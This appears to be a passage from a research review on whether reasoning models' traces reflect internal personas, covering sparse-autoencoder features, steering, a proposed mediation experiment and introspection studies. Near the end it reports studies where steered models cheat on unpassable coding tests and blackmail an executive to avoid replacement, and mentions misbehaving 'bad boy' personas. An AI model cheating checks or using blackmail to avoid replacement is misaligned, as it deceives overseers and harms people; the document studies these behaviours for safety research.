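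These are good results for a difficult task, and they show that the judge can detect multiple speakers. But every debate had at least two, so the results don't show how often the judge finds several speakers when there is only one. Recordings of one person solving a problem aloud, with hesitation and second thoughts, would test this. The chat models' traces fill some of this gap, since the judge often found only one perspective in them. But those traces contain little self-correction, so they don't show whether the judge would mistake one person who hesitates a lot for several people.

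### A feature for "Oh!"

Kim and colleagues also looked inside a network, using a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features at layer 15 of DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, a small model that DeepSeek made by training a Llama model on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. A language model judged how often each feature was active in conversational text. The researchers chose feature 30939 from those that were active mostly in conversation and near the start of a sentence. It is active on words such as "Oh!" when people are taking turns to speak. About 66 per cent of the contexts in which it is active are conversations, and it is active on about one token in 6,000.

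They steered with this feature while the model played Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player can reach 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The model solved 27.1 per cent of 1,024 puzzles without steering and 54.8 per cent with the feature added. With steering, its traces also contained more checking, more backtracking and more of all four conversational behaviours.

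Subtracting the feature lowered accuracy by only 3.3 points, to 23.8 per cent, whereas adding it raised accuracy by 27.7 points. If the model normally relied on conversational surprise to solve these puzzles, subtracting the feature should have lowered accuracy more. The steering result shows that the feature can help a model that is doing badly, but it is much weaker evidence of how the model reasons without steering.

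As a control, the researchers steered with 300 random conversational features and 300 random non-conversational ones, testing each on 16 puzzles. Accuracy averaged about 4 points higher with the conversational features. This rules out the possibility that steering with just any feature would double accuracy. It also suggests that feature 30939's effect is only partly due to its being conversational, and that this part is small. Even the 4-point difference may not be due to conversation, because the researchers required only the conversational features to be active near the start of a sentence. Features active there may have more influence on the rest of the sentence, whether or not they are conversational.

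Another possible explanation is that steering pushed the small model out of a textbook style and back into the way of working it was trained for, which includes a much longer search. In one published example, the model had to make 75 from 46, 54, 52 and 77. Without steering, it wrote a short textbook-style solution that used several numbers it hadn't been given. With steering, it began "Okay, so I have this problem", tried many combinations, wrote "Wait" repeatedly, and eventually found (46 + 54) + (52 − 77). DeepSeek-R1 usually writes like this, and the small model had learned from its traces.

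A longer search solves more Countdown puzzles regardless of how many people seem to be taking part. The researchers adjusted for length when they compared behaviours, but not when they reported the accuracies of 27.1 and 54.8 per cent. In their statistical model, checking, backtracking and similar strategies account for only about 22 per cent of the gain from steering. The rest appears as a direct effect of steering, which could include almost anything else that changed in the text.

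### When a feature follows a word

The meaning of feature 30939 is also uncertain, since a feature for "Oh!" may represent only the word. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of doubt on a large scale in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 features that best separated reasoning text from other text. They inserted a few of the tokens most associated with each feature into ordinary web text without reasoning. This made between 45 and 90 per cent of the features more active, depending on the combination.

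One of the models was the same small version of DeepSeek-R1 that Kim and colleagues steered, although Ma and colleagues used a different layer and autoencoder. In that model, the inserted tokens affected 77 of the 100 features selected with mathematical traces and 59 of the 100 selected with more general ones. Across the models, Ma and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro look for counterexamples to 248 of the features that had passed the first test. For every feature, it wrote text without reasoning that activated the feature and reworded real reasoning so that the feature stayed inactive.

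Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical reason to expect this. They treat the activation $h$ on a piece of reasoning as the sum of a fixed cue and a part that varies from one trace to the next:

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

Here $v_1$ is the direction for the cue, perhaps the word "wait", and $g$ is spread over many other directions. A sparse autoencoder is trained with a penalty on every feature it uses, so it tends to drop small contributions. Suppose the penalty subtracts 0.5 from each contribution and sets any contribution below 0.5 to zero. A cue of size 3 is reduced to 2.5. If the varying part also has norm 3 but is spread evenly over 100 directions, each contribution is only 0.3, and all of them are set to zero.

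This argument weakens the case for a society of thought without refuting it. An autoencoder could produce an "Oh!" feature whether or not the word accompanied a real change of speaker inside the network. Researchers could also fail to find a feature for each speaker even if the network represented several, because that information might be spread over many directions. Ma and colleagues say their results don't rule out such distributed representations.

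They also point out that steering with a feature for "wait" can make a model write the word more often, and so change the text that follows, even if the feature has nothing to do with reconsidering. This resembles the direct path of the self-conditioning reading. In Countdown, a model that has just written "Wait, another idea" has to produce one. To test this, researchers could add feature 30939 while preventing the model from writing "wait", "oh" and similar words. If accuracy still doubled, those words would not explain the increase.

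### More personality features, or more varied wording

Kim and colleagues' most direct evidence for personas inside the network is a count of features. They had a language model classify each of the 32,768 features, based on a short description, as related to personality, expertise or something else. The model labelled 5,455 as personality-related and 15,436 as expertise-related. After adjusting for length, traces steered with feature 30939 activated about 316 more personality features and 391 more expertise features than unsteered traces.

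The labels are broad, since they put nearly two-thirds of all features in one category or the other. The personality features that became more active after steering included "informal expressions of confusion or frustration" and "phrases related to social interaction and community engagement". These descriptions concern wording and subject matter. The steered traces are full of "hmm" and "wait", so a feature for informal confusion would be active in them even if the model had only one character.

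The rise in expertise features is another reason for caution. Countdown needs only basic arithmetic, so it is hard to see why features for expertise in programming or finance would activate more. More varied text probably activates more features of every kind. Counting the other 11,877 features would help test this, because a similar rise among them would mean the effect had little to do with personality.

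In another check, the researchers had Llama-3.1-8B read traces from four models, including DeepSeek-R1, and counted the Llama features that became active. DeepSeek-R1's traces again activated the widest range of personality and expertise features. Kim and colleagues take this as support for the judge's findings. But Llama didn't write DeepSeek-R1's traces, so this result, too, shows what a reader can pick up from the text, not what was happening in the network that produced it.

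A count over a whole trace also can't show whether the features belong together. Persona structure links several traits, so a verifier inside the network should appear as a group of features that activate together whenever the verifier speaks. Researchers could look for such groups, because the judge had already divided each trace among its perspectives. They would need to compare passages in which two perspectives do the same task, because otherwise a "verifier" group might only be features for checking.

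### Learning from dialogue and from monologue

The study's training experiments avoid some of these problems because they don't depend on what a feature means. In the first, Kim and colleagues rewarded Qwen-2.5-3B, a small pre-trained model, for correct Countdown answers in the right format. Accuracy rose from near zero to about 58 per cent over 250 steps. Questions and conflicts also became more common, although nobody had rewarded them directly. Shifts of perspective increased until about step 160, then declined as the model learned to reach answers with fewer of them.

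The researchers write that by step 120, two distinct personas had emerged and were referring to themselves as "we". Their example includes the remarks "Again no luck" and "Maybe we can try using negative numbers". But mathematicians who work alone also write "we", and the network's training data presumably included a lot of mathematics.

The second experiment compared dialogue with monologue. A larger Qwen model wrote solutions to the same 600 puzzles in both forms, all with correct final answers. Each dialogue began by introducing its characters, such as an "Extrovert mathematician focused on arithmetic heuristics", who then took turns and ended with a group consensus. The researchers fine-tuned small models on either the dialogues or the monologues, then rewarded them for correct answers.

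The models trained on dialogue improved faster at first. After 40 steps of reinforcement learning, the Qwen model trained on dialogue solved about 38 per cent of puzzles and the one trained on monologue about 28 per cent. For Llama-3.2-3B, the figures after 150 steps were 40 and 18 per cent. The two Qwen models ended up at almost the same accuracy, but the gap between the Llama models didn't close.

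This comparison is the study's best evidence that the form of a trace matters, because the dialogues and monologues had the same puzzles and final answers. It is weaker evidence that having more than one speaker matters. In the published example of a dialogue, one character reaches 20 and notices that the target is 32, and the other says "Wait, let me recalculate". The example monologue goes straight to the solution and checks it. Models trained on the dialogues may have learned how to recover from a false start, which is useful in Countdown. A fairer comparison would give the monologues the same false starts and corrections in a single voice.

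The researchers also found that training on Countdown dialogues helped a model learn to spot false political headlines, which suggests that the benefit isn't limited to arithmetic. But they compared it with a model that had no fine-tuning, so training on monologues might have helped just as much. The abstract of the ICML version, *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, mentions the advantage over base models but not the one over monologue.

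### Who is talking

Kim and colleagues write that they don't intend "to take sides" on whether a trace is discourse among simulated people or one computational mind's simulation of such discourse. They add that the distinction may not be clear even for humans, since some theories hold that individual thought develops from conversation. Under both options, something in the model simulates a discussion, which leaves out the possibility that the text merely resembles one.

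At least three accounts fit the evidence. The first, which is close to the self-conditioning reading, is that the model may have learned to repeat certain phrases because they help it solve problems, and the likeness to people talking is only superficial. The second is the mediation reading, in which the network may represent several reasoners with different roles, which become active in turn and produce both the remarks and the progress on the problem. The third, a form of the narration reading, is that the network may form competing hypotheses and strategies without any characters, and the text that works through them may happen to look like a conversation.

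The evidence is consistent with the second account, but it fits the first and third at least as well. The steering experiment used a feature for a word that expresses surprise, wording alone can activate the personality features, and the dialogues differed from the monologues in more than the number of speakers.

*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026), a later paper that shares two authors with the study, goes further, claiming that conversational structure "causally accounts for" the accuracy advantage of reasoning models and that a society of thought is debating "inside every reasoning model". Kim and colleagues compared two large reasoning models with chat models, and their correlational analysis attributed only about a fifth of the advantage to social behaviours. The steering and training experiments do support a causal effect, but in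 much smaller models and mainly on Countdown.

### Roles in the text and roles in the activations

The titles in the chemistry trace, such as planner and verifier, are close to the eight working roles that Herrmann and colleagues looked for in activations. The researchers use the word "polylogue" for the record of how strongly each role's direction is active throughout a trace, but say it doesn't imply separate agents or voices.

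The roles come from Alan Schoenfeld's 1985 work on how people solve mathematical problems, which divides the process into episodes such as reading, planning and verifying. These are functions more than characters. One person can plan and then verify without becoming someone else, and a verifier direction need not be linked to any traits beyond checking. A close match between text and activations would therefore have shown only that the network tracks what kind of work it is doing, not that it has persona structure.

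The match was not close. A paragraph scored 1 if the role the labelling model chose ranked first, 1/2 if it ranked second, 1/3 if it ranked third, and so on. Random rankings average 0.34. The table compares ranking the roles by activations with ranking them by how common they are. It also shows the layer the researchers selected for each model's directions, and each model's accuracy on exam questions with and without steering.

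| Model | Layer | Ranking by frequency | Ranking by activations | Accuracy without and with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 63.3%, 64.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 23 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 62.3%, 64.5% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 9 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 53.0%, 38.5% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | 31 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 44.4%, 48.8% |

The activations outperformed the frequency baseline in two cases, one of them by only 0.01. On Qwen, the one model not trained for reasoning, they did barely better than chance.

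The choice of layers may explain part of this pattern. The two failures came from the first layer of one network and the last layer of another, while both successes came from layers in between. The first layer represents little beyond the identity of each word, and the last mostly serves to select the next word, so neither is a promising place to look for a role. The researchers chose the layers earlier in the project, using a different set of personas, and they acknowledge that a new search might work better.

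The directions also overlap. Herrmann and colleagues measured how many independent directions the eight amount to, using a quantity called effective rank:

$$r_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \sigma_i^2\right)^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^4}$$

Each $\sigma_i^2$ is the variation along one of a set of perpendicular directions. The result would be 8 if the variation were equal along all eight and 1 if it all lay along one. The values ranged from 1.85 to 3.74. The solver and verifier directions were especially similar, so a ranking could easily confuse them. The researchers extracted every direction with the same prompt template, which may have caused some of this overlap. The weak agreement could mean that the networks don't represent these roles, or that these directions are poor measures of them.

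The same doubt applies to a mismatch in the ordinary Qwen model that might otherwise look like hidden reasoning. Its text contained almost no exploration in the middle of a response, yet the model's explorer direction stayed active there. The researchers suggest that the model could have activity it doesn't put into words, or that the direction may not be specific to exploring. If they measured the direction at the first layer, the second explanation is much more likely.

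The polylogue predicted whether an answer would be correct about as well as a summary of the network's final activations did. But it didn't clearly beat random directions, so the predictions can't depend much on what the roles mean. In the small DeepSeek model, the strongest sign of a wrong answer was a high score at the last step for the monitor role, which tracks progress. The model might still have been unsure of its answer. But the researchers limited each sequence to 3,072 tokens, and a response that reached the limit would be cut off mid-reasoning and probably marked wrong. Even a random direction might separate finished responses from unfinished ones.

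In the steering test, the researchers strengthened or weakened particular roles in the paragraphs where this was predicted to help. On 504 questions, the three gains amount to about 4, 11 and 22 more correct answers, and the loss for Phi-4-reasoning amounts to about 73 fewer. The researchers report no significance estimates and advise caution about the smaller gains. If the length limit cut off many responses, steering a model to answer sooner could also raise its score without improving its reasoning.

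Phi-4-reasoning had the best agreement between text and activations and was the only model that steering harmed. Nemotron gained the most from steering, although its activations predicted the labels less well than simple frequency did. In these four models, how well a direction matched the role in the text did not predict the effect of steering with it.

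## Which measurements of activations could decide

The polylogue study found a gap between matching a role and affecting behaviour. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, September 2026; not the group that studied o3-mini) found a similar gap when it compared the two question by question in five other models. Each model answered questions in logic, science and arithmetic twice, once directly and once after writing a reasoning trace. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to list the features active at the answer in each run, and treated these features as the model's concepts.

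They then took two kinds of measurement. The first was agreement, meaning how similar the active features were in the two runs. The second was causal effect. They removed the features that both runs shared from the activations $h$ of the direct run, and recorded how far the probability of the model's answer $y$ fell:

$$\Delta p = P(y \mid h) - P(y \mid h \text{ without the shared features})$$

If removing the features lowers the probability from 0.8 to 0.5, $\Delta p$ is 0.3.

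Agreement was generally high. In Llama-3.1-8B, on the logic questions, the main measure of agreement averaged 0.91 out of 1, while $\Delta p$ averaged 0.145. But agreement barely correlated with $\Delta p$. Across the four sets of questions and three measures of agreement, the correlation was 0.03 to 0.12 in Llama and about −0.02 to 0.22 across all five models. A question with above-average agreement was only 8 per cent more likely than usual to have an above-average causal effect.

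Some of these correlations are low because there was little variation to correlate. In Qwen3-8B, on the two sets of science questions, removing the shared features wiped out almost all of the answer's probability in at least half the cases. In Llama, removing them reduced the probability far less, but the correlations were just as weak. The study also compares features only with other features. It doesn't test whether the words of a trace match the features, or what happens to the answer when the trace changes. For persona words, it supports only the claim that finding the same concept in two places is a poor guide to how much the concept matters.

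### What each kind of evidence can rule out

A feature that is active on the words of a "bad boy" line is the weakest evidence for deciding among the three readings, because all three predict such a feature.

A persona state that is present before the first persona word is better evidence than one found only afterward, because it rules out the strongest form of the self-conditioning reading, in which the words themselves create the state. It does not rule out the narration reading, since a network can represent a character without being governed by it.

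Steering that changes behaviour shows that a direction can influence answers, but not that it influenced a particular answer the model gave without steering.

The strongest of these results would be a harmful answer that disappears when researchers suppress the persona direction, even though the trace still contains the same words, such as the "bad boy" line. This would show that the answer depended on the persona state and that the words alone were not enough to produce it. It would rule out narration as a full explanation, and also the direct path from words to behaviour. The state could still have come from either the training or the words, and researchers would have to change the words as well to find out which.

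### A crossed experiment

The experiment needs traces in which a model wrote a persona line and then chose a harmful answer. Researchers would run each trace in four versions, with either the persona line or a neutral line of similar length, such as "Let me read the question again", and with the persona direction either suppressed or left alone. They would feed the model the rest of the trace token by token, so that suppression couldn't change the text. The model would then choose between two options, one of them harmful.

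Suppression should bring the persona state down to an ordinary level, since an extreme value could disrupt the network. If $v$ is the persona direction, with length 1, and $m$ is the average projection onto it in the same model before the bad training, then

$$h \leftarrow h - (\langle h, v\rangle - m)\, v$$

If the projection is 7 and $m$ is 2, this subtracts $5v$. The suppression should start at the prompt, because a model's answer is sometimes fixed before the trace begins.

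The readings predict different patterns. In this table of invented rates, the model chose the harmful option 5 per cent of the time before the bad training, and chooses it 40 per cent of the time afterwards when nobody intervenes.

| Reading | Words kept, state left | Words replaced, state left | Words kept, state suppressed | Words replaced, state suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | 40% | 40% | 5% | 5% |
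| Self-conditioning through a persona state | 40% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Self-conditioning by the direct path | 40% | 5% | 40% | 5% |
| Narration | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

On the mediation reading, only suppressing the persona state restores the ordinary rate of harmful answers, because the state was there anyway and produced the words. If the words act by creating a persona state, either suppressing the state or replacing the words is enough to restore the ordinary rate. Doing both has no further effect, since each interrupts the same causal chain. If the words act directly, only replacing them helps. On the narration reading, neither change has any effect, because the harmful answers have some other cause.

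Feeding the model a fixed trace misses any effect a persona line has through the text that follows it. For example, the line might lead to a reckless plan three sentences later, and the plan might lead to the answer. If the later text is fixed, the plan remains even when the line is removed. A second round, in which the model rewrites everything after the line, would capture this effect. But suppression in that round would also change the text, so the two rounds would measure different things and researchers would need both.

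### Total and mediated effects

Real traces would probably give a mixture. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the four rates came out at 40, 25, 15 and 10 per cent, in the order of the table.

Causal mediation analysis is a statistical method for dividing up such a result. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), which applied it to gender bias in language models, explains it with a drug that affects a patient's health directly but also causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and that affects their health too. In the crossed experiment, the persona words correspond to the drug and the persona state to the aspirin.

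Let $Y(w, p)$ be the rate of harmful answers with words $w$ and state $p$, where $w$ is 1 if the persona line is kept and 0 if it is replaced. Let $P(w)$ be the state that arises by itself when the model reads those words. Then

$$\text{total effect} = Y(1, P(1)) - Y(0, P(0))$$

$$\text{direct effect} = Y(1, P(0)) - Y(0, P(0))$$

$$\text{mediated effect} = Y(1, P(1)) - Y(1, P(0))$$

The direct and mediated effects add up to the total. Measuring $Y(1, P(0))$ requires a fifth version of the experiment, in which the model reads the persona line but its persona state has the value it would have had without the line. Researchers can set this up by recording the projection onto the persona direction in the run with the neutral line and patching those values into the run with the persona line.

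Suppose the fifth version gives 30 per cent. The total effect of the words is then 40 − 25 = 15 points, of which 30 − 25 = 5 are direct and 40 − 30 = 10 pass through the persona state. Full suppression couldn't have separated these two effects, because it also removes the part of the state that was present before the words. That part accounts for another 15 points, the drop from 25 to 10 per cent when researchers suppress the state after replacing the line.

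Of the 40 per cent, 5 points were already present before the bad training, and another 5 come from a cause that is neither the words nor the state. The words contribute 5 directly and 10 through the state, and the state contributes 15 independently of the words. Those 15 points, which fit the mediation reading, are the largest part, but they are less than half of the 35 points that the bad training added. The parts add up neatly to 40 because the invented rates contain no interactions. In a real model, the words might have a stronger direct effect when the persona is already active, and the split would then depend on the order of the comparisons.

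Small effects also take many runs to measure. With 200 runs of each version, the 15-point total effect would have a standard error of about 5 points, small enough to detect the effect. The 5-point difference between the last two columns would have a standard error of about 3 points, so it could easily be due to chance. With 2,000 runs of each, that standard error would fall to about 1 point.

### False results and how to avoid them

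A probe trained on traces that name villains may respond only to the names. The insertion test that Ma and colleagues applied to supposed reasoning features would work here too. They counted a feature as driven by tokens if inserting those tokens raised its activation by at least 0.8 standard deviations. For a persona direction, researchers could insert "bad boy persona" into a trace about train timetables. They could also reword a reckless trace so that it no longer names or voices a character. If the direction tracks more than vocabulary, its activation should stay low in the first trace and high in the second.

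If steering damages a model's ability to write coherent plans, the model will also write fewer harmful ones. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) used weaker steering on a version of Google's Gemma model whose refusals the researchers had removed, because stronger steering made its answers incoherent. Building the steering direction from more examples may help. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), ten examples were enough to find a direction, but directions built from a hundred or more allowed stronger steering before coherence collapsed.

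Discarding incoherent answers only partly solves the problem, because the remaining answers may be unusual ones. Trying a range of strengths and checking at each one that the model can still do unrelated tasks is safer. Questions with two options in random order also offer some protection. A badly damaged model would pick the harmful option about half the time, so in the example above damage would raise the rate from 40 per cent towards 50 rather than lower it to 5.

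**Missing random directions.** *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) reports that in an early test on GPT-2-XL, a random vector changed more of the output tokens than an "anger" vector of the same length. Counting changed tokens would have made the random vector look more powerful, even though it didn't noticeably change the kind of text the model wrote. A random direction usually has very little effect on a specific target. In a test in *Genesis Steering* (2026), it scored 0.01 at a strength where the constructed vectors scored 0.87 to 0.98.

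The comparison should also match the size of the intervention. On easy science questions, Wang, Wang and colleagues found that removing the shared features from Gemma-2-9B lowered the answer's probability by 0.81, while removing random features of the same total size lowered it by 0.07. In Llama-3.1-8B the figures were 0.37 and 0.17, so nearly half of the apparent effect there could come from removing anything of that size. In the crossed experiment, researchers should suppress many random directions to the same extent and count only the difference between their effect and that of the persona directions. Directions for harmless characters, such as a janitor, would be a stricter comparison because they would show whether any change of persona has the same effect.

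**Backup routes.** A network can carry the same information along several paths, so if researchers block one, another may take over. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* tested Gemma's ability to detect an artificial change to its own activations, and neither of two interventions came close to removing it. Detection fell from 66 to 39 per cent when the researchers altered the part of the change that lay along the single most important direction, and to 44 per cent when they altered everything except that part.

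The remedy is to suppress a group of related directions at many layers, then use a fresh probe at a later layer to check that the persona state hasn't come back. Researchers can also add the state to the model from before the bad training, give it a neutral trace, and see whether harmful answers appear. This second test is useful because backup routes can hide the effect of removing the state but not of adding it.

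The narration reading predicts no effect in any version of the experiment, but researchers would also see no effect if they had suppressed the wrong direction. A direction that widely separates two sets of examples isn't necessarily the right one, since *What Can We Actually Steer?* found no correlation between the size of the separation and success in steering. Averages can also hide an effect. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) cites a finding by Tan and colleagues that vectors made by the usual subtraction push behaviour the wrong way on 30 to 50 per cent of inputs. If suppression raised harmful answers by 20 points on half the questions and lowered them by 20 on the other half, the average change would be zero and the persona would look irrelevant.

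Researchers should therefore report the effect for each question, and should first show that the direction works in a case where the answer is known. For example, they could prompt the model to act as a reckless bad boy and confirm that suppressing the direction restores its normal behavior. A persona that comes from training may use a slightly different direction from a prompted one, so researchers should ideally repeat the experiment with directions found in different ways. Without such a check, a null result is almost no evidence for narration.

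### When researchers inject a state, does the model name it?

The crossed experiment tests what produces the answer, but not whether a persona state produces the persona words, which is the other half of the mediation reading. The nearest evidence comes from introspection experiments, in which researchers put a state into a network and ask the model about it.

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic began this line of work in October 2025 with *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. Lindsey told Claude models that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into their activations, sometimes did so, and asked whether they noticed anything. When Lindsey injected a direction for text in capital letters, Claude Opus 4.1 reported what seemed to be an injected thought related to loudness or shouting, before it had written anything that could have revealed the concept. At the best layer and injection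 strength, Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time. Lindsey stresses that the models still usually fail, and that the colourful details in such replies may be invented.

Lederman and Mahowald repeated the experiment with 821 concepts in two large open-weight models. Qwen3-235B reported an injection in up to 53.9 per cent of usable replies, depending on the layer, but named the right concept in at most 13.9 per cent. It reported none in 30 runs without an injection, though a true false-alarm rate of almost 10 per cent could still produce that result. Injection also made the model agree with some strange suggestions. At one setting, it reported feeling as if it had hands 29 per cent of the time, and it agreed in 16 per cent of coherent replies that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It said yes more often to the real question at that setting,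 so it does seem to detect some injections in addition to having a tendency to say yes.

For persona words, the most interesting result is that almost three-quarters of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple", whatever the concept had been. The model seems to fill in a stock example when it can't identify the change. "DAN" and "bad boy" could be similar stock examples. A model in an unusual internal state might write the most familiar name for a chatbot that misbehaves, even if the state had little in common with that character. The words would then be good evidence that the model's state had changed, but they wouldn't reliably identify the change.

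Even the detection may be less specific than it looks. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) added a condition that left the activations alone and told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often classified this as an injected thought. When the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a separate answer, Llama did little better than chance and Qwen mostly chose "no intervention". They attribute this to the models responding to irregularity in general. They argue that success on the original test doesn't show introspection, but they don't claim that models can't introspect.

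However, the mediation reading doesn't require introspection. It requires a persona state to make persona words more likely, and the state could do that by directly promoting related words as the model writes. Lederman and Mahowald found something like this effect. When they stopped steering at the end of the prompt instead of continuing through the reply, the model named the right concept much less often, so naming seems to depend largely on the direction being active while the model writes. A bad persona that is active throughout a trace could get its name into the text in the same way.

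The reliability of a model's self-reports may also depend on which character is speaking. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found that Gemma detected injections most reliably when it answered as the Assistant. When the researchers rewrote the exchange as a dialogue between Alice and Bob, or as a scene in a story, the model began to report injections that hadn't happened. The ability also depended on post-training, since the pre-trained model reported an injection about 40 per cent of the time whether or not there had been one. If these results carry over to reasoning traces, a model that has drifted away from the Assistant might be especially unreliable when it describes its own persona.

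A model can also register a state without reporting it. Lederman and Mahowald examined trials in which their models said they had noticed nothing, and measured the probabilities the middle layers implied for "yes" and "no". The odds of "yes" were often 10 to 1,000 times higher than in runs without an injection, but the later layers then suppressed them. *Latent Introspection* (2026) likewise looked for signals in the probabilities of a smaller Qwen model, after steering the model only while it processed the first turn of the conversation. Removing Gemma's refusal direction raised its detection rate from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, but also raised its false alarm rate from zero to 7.3 per cent. Training a model to refuse may therefore also train it to deny having unusual states. Researchers who study persona words should record the words' probability at each point in the trace, as well as whether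 the model wrote them.

These experiments injected concepts such as bread and asked about them directly. A test for personas would inject a "reckless adviser" direction into a reasoning model, give it ordinary questions that don't mention personas, and count the persona words in its traces. Comparing that count with the counts for random directions and a "careful adviser" direction would show whether the words are specific to the reckless state. Researchers could also take a model that already writes persona words after bad training and let it write freely while they suppress the persona direction from the prompt onward. If the words became rarer, the state was helping to produce them. If the harmful answers disappeared but the words persisted, the words had a separate source, and anyone who correctly inferred the persona from the trace did so only by luck.

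### A state that leaves no trace in the text

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest case of an internal state changing behaviour without showing in the words. The researchers extracted directions for 171 emotions from Claude Sonnet 4.5, using short stories the model wrote about characters feeling each one. The instructions forbade naming the emotion or using a direct synonym, so the directions can't depend simply on the word. The researchers also measured the directions at the colon after "Assistant", just before the reply. When a user mentioned taking a painkiller, the "afraid" direction became more active there as the dose rose to dangerous levels, although only a number in the prompt changed.

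Sofroniew and colleagues then gave the model seven programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass, and steered it with the "desperate" direction. The rate of cheating rose from about 5 per cent when they subtracted the direction to about 70 per cent when they added it. In one task, which required adding up a list of numbers impossibly fast, the model cheated in 30 per cent of runs without steering, in all runs with a moderate push towards desperation, and in none with an equal push away from it. In the published transcript, the steered model calmly works out that the test lists follow a regular pattern and writes a shortcut that works only for such lists. The researchers could see no clear sign of desperation in the transcript.

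Subtracting the "calm" direction led to just as much cheating, but the text was very different. The model wrote "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." and asked whether it was supposed to cheat. A reader would therefore have noticed only one of the two interventions from the text.

The effect of the "desperate" direction does sometimes show in the text. In a test where the model could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced, steering towards desperation raised the rate of blackmail from 22 to 72 per cent, and the reasoning grew frantic. How often a state shows in the text evidently depends on both the task and the state. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the work, limits the finding about invisible desperation to "some cases", and neither account gives the number of cases.

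The blackmail test also shows why researchers should try several steering strengths. Steering the model slightly towards anger increased blackmail, but steering it strongly reduced blackmail, because the model told the whole company about the executive's affair and could no longer use it as a threat. An experiment at only the higher strength would have suggested that anger makes the model behave better. Steering towards "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, which is some evidence that the effect of desperation didn't come just from steering in general.

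In this study, unlike the one on shared concepts, measuring a direction predicted its effect well. Across 35 emotions, how closely an emotion's activity followed the model's preferences between tasks predicted how much steering with that emotion would change those preferences (correlation 0.85). But this study compared emotions, averaging over many tasks, while the study of shared concepts compared single questions. A measurement that reliably shows which directions matter in general can still be a poor guide to what caused one answer, which is the kind of question a "bad boy" line in a trace raises.

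Desperation isn't a persona, though. The same directions are active for the user's emotions and for those of fictional characters, and they follow whatever emotion is relevant at that point in the text instead of staying with one speaker. They don't bind a set of traits into a character, as persona structure must. The cheating also came from states the researchers imposed. In an unsteered run, the "desperate" direction became more active as the tests kept failing and less active once the shortcut passed them, but that is a correlation. Because the model wrote new text in every steered run, the experiments also didn't hold the words fixed as the crossed experiment would. Still, the experiments show that a state can change what a model does while its reasoning looks calm and methodical, which makes it plausible that a persona could do the same.
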